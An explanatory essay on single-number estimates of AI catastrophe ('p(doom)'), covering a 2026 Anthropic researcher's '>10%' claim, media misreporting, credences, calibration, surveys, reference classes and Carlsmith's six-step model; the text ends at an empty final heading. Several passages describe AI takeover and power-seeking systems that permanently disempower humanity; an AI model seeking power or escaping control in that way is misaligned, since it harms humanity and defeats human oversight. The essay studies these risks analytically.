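# How to State and Interpret Single-Number Estimates of AI Catastrophe

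## What a p(doom) figure is

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who work on AI usually state it as one percentage, and often leave out the date and the definition. In September 2026 the term moved from their circles into general news. On the 8th of that month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on the social network X that AI "could kill all humans". He added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them.)

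Hubinger was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that day and written that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, printed both posts the next morning, along with one by Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to have one. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't support an estimate of 10% over one of 3% or 40%.

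### How the figure spread

Within a day, the story had spread beyond the technology press to TheWrap, an entertainment industry site, in Welch (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Some coverage changed the original claim. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted "more than" and described the figure as the risk without proper safeguards, a condition absent from the post. A Chinese article from 凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), credited the figure to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, took "the next decade" to end in 2030, which was Coxon's horizon, not Hubinger's. The difference matters because, if the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

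One reaction was alarm. VandeHei and Allen conceded that readers had no way to validate warnings this vague, but thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admitted that he had put off thinking about the question because he feared the moral responsibilities an answer might bring.

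Others responded that Hubinger had made the number up. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise, so a journalist who hears "10%" from an alignment lead takes it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" that relies on the speaker's reputation instead of data. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked, "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?"

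Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has criticized the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, who had put the risk at 10% to 20%. Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the figure was "not grounded on science" and said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Two days earlier, Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, had quoted Huang as saying "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday. Huang's 0% is also a p(doom), and he has no more data on extinctions than Hinton has.

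Hinton accepts the complaint's premise. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, the day after Hubinger's post, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. In October he answered Huang through the Guardian. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his reply, which was that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is awkward because buses crash often enough for somebody to count, which gives the passenger reason to believe the 10%, and Huang disputes that anybody has such a reason with AI.

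### Where the term came from, and how far the figures range

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often put percentages on their beliefs. It remained half-joking insider shorthand until 2023. After OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, began to warn the public, and reporters started asking people across the industry for a number. Some critics think people exchange these numbers mostly for social reasons, to show that they belong among those who take the risk seriously. Harford adds small talk and the wish for attention as motives.

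The answers cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100.

| Who | When | Figure | Outcome in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | AI "doomsday" |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he thought less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| The founder of the website 15.ai | September 2026 | under 1% | Human extinction due to AI by 2100, allowing for human efforts to prevent it |
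| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | April 2023 | about 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, given that someone creates superintelligence |
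| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | undated | 99.99% | AI causing an existential catastrophe |

The last column shows that these people were not all answering the same question, so some of the spread is not disagreement. Yampolskiy's figure comes from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked every respondent the same question, the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high figures.

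### Frequencies and credences

Much of the complaint depends on what a probability is. Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a century of aviation records. Those odds are a frequency, the number of deaths divided by the number of journeys. Nobody can calculate a frequency for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and would leave no one to record it.

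A credence is a probability in another sense, a degree of belief. It is how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. People often act on credences about one-off events. For example, an underwriter who insures a new rocket's launch has to set a premium before the rocket has ever flown.

A credence can be defined exactly by betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who considers £10 the fair price, and would buy for less or sell for more, has a credence of 10% in the event. If they buy that ticket for £10 and also pay £95 for one that pays £100 if the event does *not* happen, they have spent £105 on a certain return of £100, so they lose £5 either way. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, generalised this into the argument that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability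 can be offered a set of bets that they would accept but that loses for certain. Credences, including those in one-off events, are coherent if they don't allow such a set of bets.

A test of whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other is easy to pass. A person who gives 10% to catastrophe and 90% to its absence passes, and so does a person who gives 95% and 5%. The test does not show whether either estimate is accurate.

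Another problem with bets on extinction is that no winner could collect. An interviewer can avoid this problem by asking someone whether the catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. If the person can't choose between the two, their credence is about 10%.

Several of the September remarks are easier to interpret if a p(doom) figure is read as a credence. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such estimates is making a "wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling". That describes where the number comes from, but a gut feeling can still be a credence. In 2024 he had given two estimates himself, over 50% on his own impression alone and 10% to 20% once he allowed for the views of others. Bengio explained some of the reasoning behind his 2023 estimate of 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI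 within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn on humanity at scale. Someone who literally held Huang's 0% as a credence would sell, for a penny, a ticket that paid any sum in the event of catastrophe. Huang probably meant that the risk was too small to be worth discussing, which is a less extreme claim.

### Calibration

A credence can be coherent and still be worthless as a guide. The usual check is calibration, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 different events, such as election upsets, bank failures and late product launches, and about 20 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 60 happen, this person's "10%" has meant something closer to 30%, and listeners should adjust. The events needn't resemble one another, and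 none has to happen twice, so one-off judgments can build up a track record.

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is also a degree of belief about a single day, even though, as Shendruk rightly says, physics and centuries of data support it. Such forecasts are respectable because anyone can check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days when forecasters said 30%.

One outcome is very weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Calibration is also only part of forecasting skill. In the example, a person who said "10%" for all 200 events without reading about any of them would be exactly as well calibrated as the forecaster, but would have no idea which events were more likely.

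The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring experts' predictions, found that many were too vague to score. According to Harford, Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Harford notes that waiting does not work well when the forecast is about the death of all humans. Tetlock is now working on a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of increasing severity, starting at a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds, on the theory that the smaller disasters may be informative about the largest. It is still hard to know how far a good record on ordinary questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

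### Why climate assessment is the comparison

Climate experts had to publish judgments of this sort before AI experts did. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has spent about 25 years working out how its authors should report uncertainty, including a fixed scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. As with AI, records and models alone do not settle every question, so its authors also use expert judgment. Its assessments often extend to 2100, and the stakes are high enough that small probabilities matter. Gowers makes the same point about AI, calculating that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

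P(doom) estimates most resemble climate forecasts in that both depend on human choices. How warm the world is in 2100 depends on what people emit, which depends partly on whether they believe the warnings. The outcome of AI development likewise depends partly on how people respond to warnings. The founder of 15.ai estimated under 1%, expecting that people will always find ways to intervene. Someone who shared all of the founder's beliefs about the technology but doubted that people would intervene could estimate 50%.

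The main difference is that climate science has tested physical models. These models start from known physics, such as the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and researchers can run them over the past century and compare the results with recorded temperatures. No model of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, has passed a test of that kind. AI forecasters can state their judgments the way the climate panel does, but they lack the kind of evidence that supports many of its findings.

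Readers of a figure like Hubinger's therefore need to know what event and date it covers, what it is based on, how firm it is, and whether the forecaster has shown any skill at such forecasts. It would also help to know why informed people's estimates differ so much, and how much the number would have to change before it should change a decision.

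## Which event the number is about

Hubinger specified the outcome, the death of all humans, and the period, the next decade. His post does not make clear whether he would count a plague that terrorists designed with the help of AI, or whether he was assuming that companies carry on much as they do now. A forecaster who gives a probability of this kind has to specify five things: the outcome, what counts as AI causing it, the time window, the conditions (whatever the forecaster takes as given, such as someone building superintelligence), and the baseline (what the forecaster assumes people will do to reduce the risk). Changing any of the five will change the number, often by a factor of two or more, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same.

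### The outcome

Near the start of his essay, Gowers says in a parenthesis that he will use "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Few people who give a figure define the event this carefully. The usual definition of existential catastrophe covers several outcomes, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any meaningful influence over the future of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people may be alive and even well off. Disempowerment can happen abruptly, through an AI takeover, or slowly, as institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can't take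 them back. In the slow case, no single disaster marks the date.

A claim of extinction needs the longest argument. People live in many places and in different circumstances, so a global disaster would not be enough to cause extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, intervention, survival and adaptation would all have to fail as well. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a takeover would end in literal extinction about a quarter of the time and would kill, on average, about half of the people now living. Somebody who puts takeover at 20% and accepts his guess should put extinction from takeover at about 5%. A newspaper could report either figure as this person's p(doom).

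Some forecasters use a lower bar, the death of at least 10% of people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, used this threshold for a "catastrophe". It includes disasters from which humanity recovers. If someone sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills a billion people but leaves the survivors in charge, their figure for this outcome is at least 15%, three times their figure for extinction.

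Public statements often switch between outcomes. Fortune (2023) reported that Paul Christiano gave "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and also a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. The two estimates are compatible if the larger one includes futures in which most people live but humanity has lost its prospects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The Daily Show* that there was a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad". *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he said "extinction" when asked to clarify. If the 70% included any chance of the similarly bad outcomes, his figure for extinction alone should have been lower.

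### What counts as caused by AI

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all in AI circles for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. Sienicki and Sienicki list four: misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. When a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, the system may be doing exactly what its user wants, in which case aligning it better with its user would not help.

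Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 6% from misaligned AI, 3% from people using AI as a weapon, and 2% from a nuclear war that one state starts because a rival is about to build superintelligence. If the overlaps are negligible, the forecaster can truthfully report 6%, 9% or 11% as the chance of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). This wording seems to allow the widest count, since the war would not have happened without that development. The war probably would not count under Hubinger's "AI could kill all humans".

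### The time window

Irving gives no date for the deaths. He writes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but that is the period in which the deaths could still be prevented, and they could happen much later. If AI systems took control in 2034 and killed everyone in 2050, a forecaster with a ten-year window would need to have said beforehand which event the window applied to.

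Even when the event is clear, nobody can convert an estimate from one window to another without knowing how the risk is spread over time. Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe in any one year, given that it has not happened yet, and suppose that *h* never changes. The chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, so the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

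If the yearly risk *h* is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means that (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05%. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the same yearly risk compounds to 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. So a person who says 10% for the decade and expects every later year to be as dangerous as this one should say about 54% when an interviewer asks about 2100.

Many people who worry about AI instead expect one dangerous transition, the years in which humans first build systems that could overpower them. If that transition falls within the decade and humanity comes through it, most of the danger is over. If every year after 2036 then carries a risk of only 0.01%, the total by 2100 is 10.6%. The ten-year figure is the same in both cases, so two people who hold these views would seem to agree until somebody changed the date in the question. Irving's remark about the next two to ten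 years fits the single transition better. A constant yearly risk would suit someone who thinks that each new generation of AI brings a fresh chance of disaster and that the problem is never permanently solved.

### Conditions and the baseline

Many figures are conditional probabilities: they give the chance of the outcome on the assumption that something else is the case. Imagine two people who both think that AI systems would take over in 20% of cases if transformative AI arrived this century, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Both think a takeover impossible without it. One puts its arrival at 90% and the other at 20%. Their unconditional figures are then

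0.9 × 0.2 = 18% and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

The people who gave 18% and 4% agree about how dangerous the technology would be but disagree about whether anyone will build it, so a journalist who prints the two numbers together will wrongly appear to be contrasting an optimist with a pessimist about AI safety. People can also report the same number while disagreeing about both questions. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive and puts the danger at 10% if it does will report 10%, and so will someone who gives its arrival a 20% chance and puts the danger at 50%.

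The table of estimates above gives Irving's 50% as conditional on someone creating superintelligence, but he states no such condition in his own essay. The difference is small if he is nearly sure that somebody will create it. If he thought the chance was 80%, a conditional 50% would come to 40% overall. In September, Christiano said he expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die". He gave no probability that people would build it that way, so his statement doesn't imply an overall figure.

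The baseline is also a condition, but it needs its own entry because forecasters often leave it out and it concerns the one thing the audience can change. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that someone accepts his figure, thinks it 60% likely that governments or companies will act, and believes that action would cut the risk to 10%. This person's overall estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%, so quoting 70% as their forecast would make it about twice as high as it is.

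In October, Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the ten-year chance of AI killing humanity at one in three and added, "It depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*). The figure may be his average over everything people might do, or it may describe the present course, in which case the remark means that people could still lower it. Christiano avoided this ambiguity in a public lecture a few weeks later. He said the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He gave a separate figure for what he actually expects, maybe 20% within a year, for a broader outcome in which misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. A baseline in which nobody does anything about the risk would be harder to define than his, since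 developers already do some safety work.

| Speaker (2026) | Figure | Outcome and cause | Window | Conditions and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | not stated |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI | none for the deaths; the next two to ten years decide the outcome | not stated in his essay |
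| Williams | reportedly 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or slowdown |
| Turner | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years | "It depends on what we do next" |
| Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | not stated | the fastest, easiest development |
| Christiano | maybe 20% | misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | one year | what he expects overall |

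### How reports lose the terms

Like Shendruk, the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moves Hubinger's deadline to 2030. Its summary line puts the odds of humans still existing by then at "almost 90 per cent". The date probably comes from Coxon's post, which had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 22% over ten years, so the misquotation roughly doubles the estimate.

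Leong (2026) makes a mistake in the opposite direction. The headline, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attaches Hubinger's ten years to Coxon and omits the probability. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) treated Williams's estimate similarly. Its Malayalam headline translates roughly as "humans may face extinction in three years", followed by an OpenAI safety expert's call for quick regulation. It keeps the three-year window but omits both the 70% and the assumption that made the figure so high.

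Other headlines combined a probability with "could", as in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that AI will have the ability to do so, which leaves open how likely it would be to use that ability. If that second probability were 20%, the chance of extinction would be 2%. Hubinger contributed to the confusion by writing that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it" was over 10%, but the context shows that he meant the killing, not the ability. A headline of ordinary length had room for the estimate's details, since Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept the "over", the outcome and the decade.

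Christiano's distinction fared worst. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opened by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given the coin-flip odds for the fastest path, without a date, and his one-year figure was 20%. Wilkins quoted both remarks accurately further down, but that does little to help readers who stop at the first sentence.

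### What the surveys can show

A survey should identify the event more clearly, since its questions are written in advance. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known one, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 5% median and 14.4% mean given earlier come from only one of three versions of the extinction question, each given to a different group of respondents.

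| What respondents had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked only about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version, but together the answers are incoherent. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made almost no difference, although anyone who believed in a constant yearly risk would have given a much higher figure without it. Perhaps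 respondents expected any catastrophe to come within the century, or perhaps they gave little thought to the date. In any case, wording can change these medians by a factor of two, so a difference of that size between surveys doesn't mean much.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from within the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and objected to a condition in several questions, which told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify what would cause extinction, or what the AI could do and when. His objection is fair, but the version that named a cause,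 if only in general terms, drew higher answers. Greater precision might not have produced the lower numbers that the critics seem to expect.

The sample is also open to doubt. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email and are more eager to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace defended the project by saying it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey supports a modest answer, since half of the published AI researchers who replied when asked for a number gave 5% or more. Dietterich doubted that most of them had done any careful risk analysis, so the 5% is better evidence of opinion than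 of the risk. Their opinions were also mixed, as about 55% of those who answered a question on public worries about future AI risks attributed the worries largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

A much smaller survey from February 2026 gives a far higher figure. Its 59 respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, all attending the same invitation-only meeting. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

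The question sets a date but not a cause, so a nuclear war in which AI played no part would count. Respondents also interpreted the outcome differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. These two could expect the same future and give very different numbers. The median also doesn't show whether respondents are more or less worried than Hubinger. A 25% risk by 2100 is about 4% over the next ten years if every year is equally dangerous, but close to 25% if all the risk comes from one transition this decade.

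People who devote their careers to a risk tend to think it is large, and after the organisers published the results, critics said the invitations had favoured one school of thought even within AI safety. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, though it is good evidence that informed people who worry about AI disagree enormously.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London project. Instead of asking for a probability of catastrophe, they asked respondents to write an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risks. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability of catastrophe, and someone who put extinction at 5% could still have named fraud or job losses as the greater worry. Unlike the AI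 Impacts questions, this one did not prompt respondents to think about extinction, so the result is good evidence that few AI researchers think of it first.

O'Donovan and colleagues then recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public, rather than speculate about future ones. The ranking alone can't justify that. Most homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their main worry.

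## Whether there are grounds for any particular number

A forecaster who has specified the event, its causes, the date and the baseline still has to explain why the answer is 10% and not 1% or 40%. Gold complained that nobody has data on extinction by AI, a model of it, or a record of predicting it. Two years earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a fuller version of that complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can put probabilities on one-off events, and they don't mind researchers or companies doing so about AI, but they object to governments acting on the results.

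### The argument against acting on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stating a probability gives people no reason to believe it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without seeing the evidence. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. But a government that restricts what people may do has to give reasons, they argue, and in a liberal democracy it should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would immediately harm the people and companies who benefit from open models in order to reduce a speculative risk later.

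They then consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. The forecaster could point to past cases, as a car insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers, or calculate the figure from a model that both sides trust. Failing those, the forecaster could offer only a judgment and ask for trust because earlier judgments turned out well. They argue that no past case is similar enough to extinction by AI and that nobody has a trustworthy model of it, which leaves the forecaster's judgment. They also think that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecast of something so rare is reliable. If they are right about all of this, a 10% risk cited by a minister is a guess.

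### Past cases

Anyone who estimates a probability from past cases has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. Statisticians call the chosen set a reference class. The choice hardly matters for a coin toss, and car insurers who use different accident data might get estimates that differ by 20% or so, which they can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock's example is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done that, but it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the choice much harder still for extinction by AI, though they describe the difference as one of degree.

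An event can have a good reference class even if nobody has ever seen it. People have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to work out how often much larger ones should happen. They can then use nuclear test data and a few assumptions from physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is reasonable because small and large impacts are the same process at different scales.

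Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, tried something similar with human disasters in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them epidemics, wars or famines. That works out to a chance of about 2% a year. Disasters with ten times the death rate were about a tenth as frequent, so he puts the chance of one that kills 10% of people at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

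Extending Steinhardt's line to a disaster that kills everyone would give 0.02% a year, or 0.2% per decade, which is a fiftieth of Hubinger's figure. Steinhardt does not do this, and he would have had no physical theory to justify it. A famine that kills 1% of people and an event that kills everyone are probably not the same process at different scales. The pattern also fails for small disasters, since those that killed 0.1% of people happened less than half as often as the line predicts.

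Steinhardt also looked at the extinction of other species. The fossil record suggests that a typical species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any given year. But between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread across the world, about 34% of mammals went extinct, compared with the 4% expected from the background rate. Steinhardt thinks human hunting was probably the main cause outside islands. A forecaster who considers humanity an ordinary species should start from one in a million a year, while one who compares us to mammals meeting a more capable newcomer might start from one in three. Those mammal extinctions took 40,000 years, so the second forecaster also has to guess whether AI would work faster. Steinhardt also questions whether years are the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before, so if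 growth causes catastrophes, they should now be more frequent, but he doesn't see that in his data.

Past inventions are a third possible reference class, and none has wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event that has not happened in *n* trials at 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. A forecaster who counts ten inventions that people feared might end the world gets 1/12, or about 8%, for the next one, while counting a hundred major inventions of any kind gives about 1%. The forecaster has to choose which inventions to count, because the formula does not settle that.

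Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such classes reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That is slightly too strong, because Steinhardt also uses his data to ask what past killers had in common, and finds that several could copy themselves or coordinate in groups, as AI systems can. He also counts it in AI's favour that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale. On balance, he expects AI to add ten percentage points to the 5% he draws from history, and he presents this as a personal expectation. Two-thirds of his 15% estimate therefore rests on his judgment about AI.

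### Models and multiplied steps

Narayanan and Kapoor mention a type of model that estimates when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as the brain. They call the assumptions tenuous, and rightly add that the method doesn't address loss of control. The best-known attempt to estimate the risk of losing control step by step is Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

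In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, about the same steps. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Step (assuming the steps above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
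| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
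| Product of all six | about 5% | about 0.2% |

The table shows where the two sides disagree, which a single number could not. The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that people would reach the point where misaligned systems are tempting to deploy, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They gave a 0.5% chance that this would then lead to catastrophe, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. Some of that gap is moral, because the last step depends on how bad a future under AI control would be, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that question.

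Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. On incentives, for example, he leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of which plans or understands power, could do most of the valuable work. But a reader could accept every reason and still choose a different percentage. With pessimistic and optimistic inputs, his total ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, thirteen months after publication, he raised it to over 10%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated the probability of each step without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both men work in the same small field and would have heard many of the same arguments.

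Multiplication can also introduce errors, because it is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people find that hard to imagine. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of four steps is 90% likely, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each is 10% likely. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. The correct answer is about 33%, because if the early steps happen, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps likely too. Dependence can also lower the answer. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, and a forecaster who ignores that possibility will overstate the chance of the next step.

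Another error arises because people are reluctant to write 99%, so every extra step tends to reduce the product. Ten steps given 90% each multiply to 35%, even if most of them were nearly certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. The same reluctance inflates the risk when a forecaster lists what has to go right. If survival requires five safeguards to hold and each gets 90%, the chance of disaster is 41%. Carlsmith checked for such effects by rewriting his argument with three steps instead of six, and again as a list of ways for things to go well. He got about 5% every time, though he concedes that he was already used to the six-step version. The superforecasters put the whole chain at 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of medians generally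 isn't the median of the products, but it makes either figure hard to defend to within a factor of five.

The product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Systems that lack one of Carlsmith's three properties might still seek power, and people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he excludes misuse by people altogether. But someone who answers the whole question at once, without going through the steps, can easily forget how many things have to happen, which may have inflated some of the answers to AI Impacts' questions.

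The sceptic is right that no trusted model exists. Carlsmith replaced one guess with six, but he gave reasons for each, so other people can say which ones they reject.

### Replies to the argument

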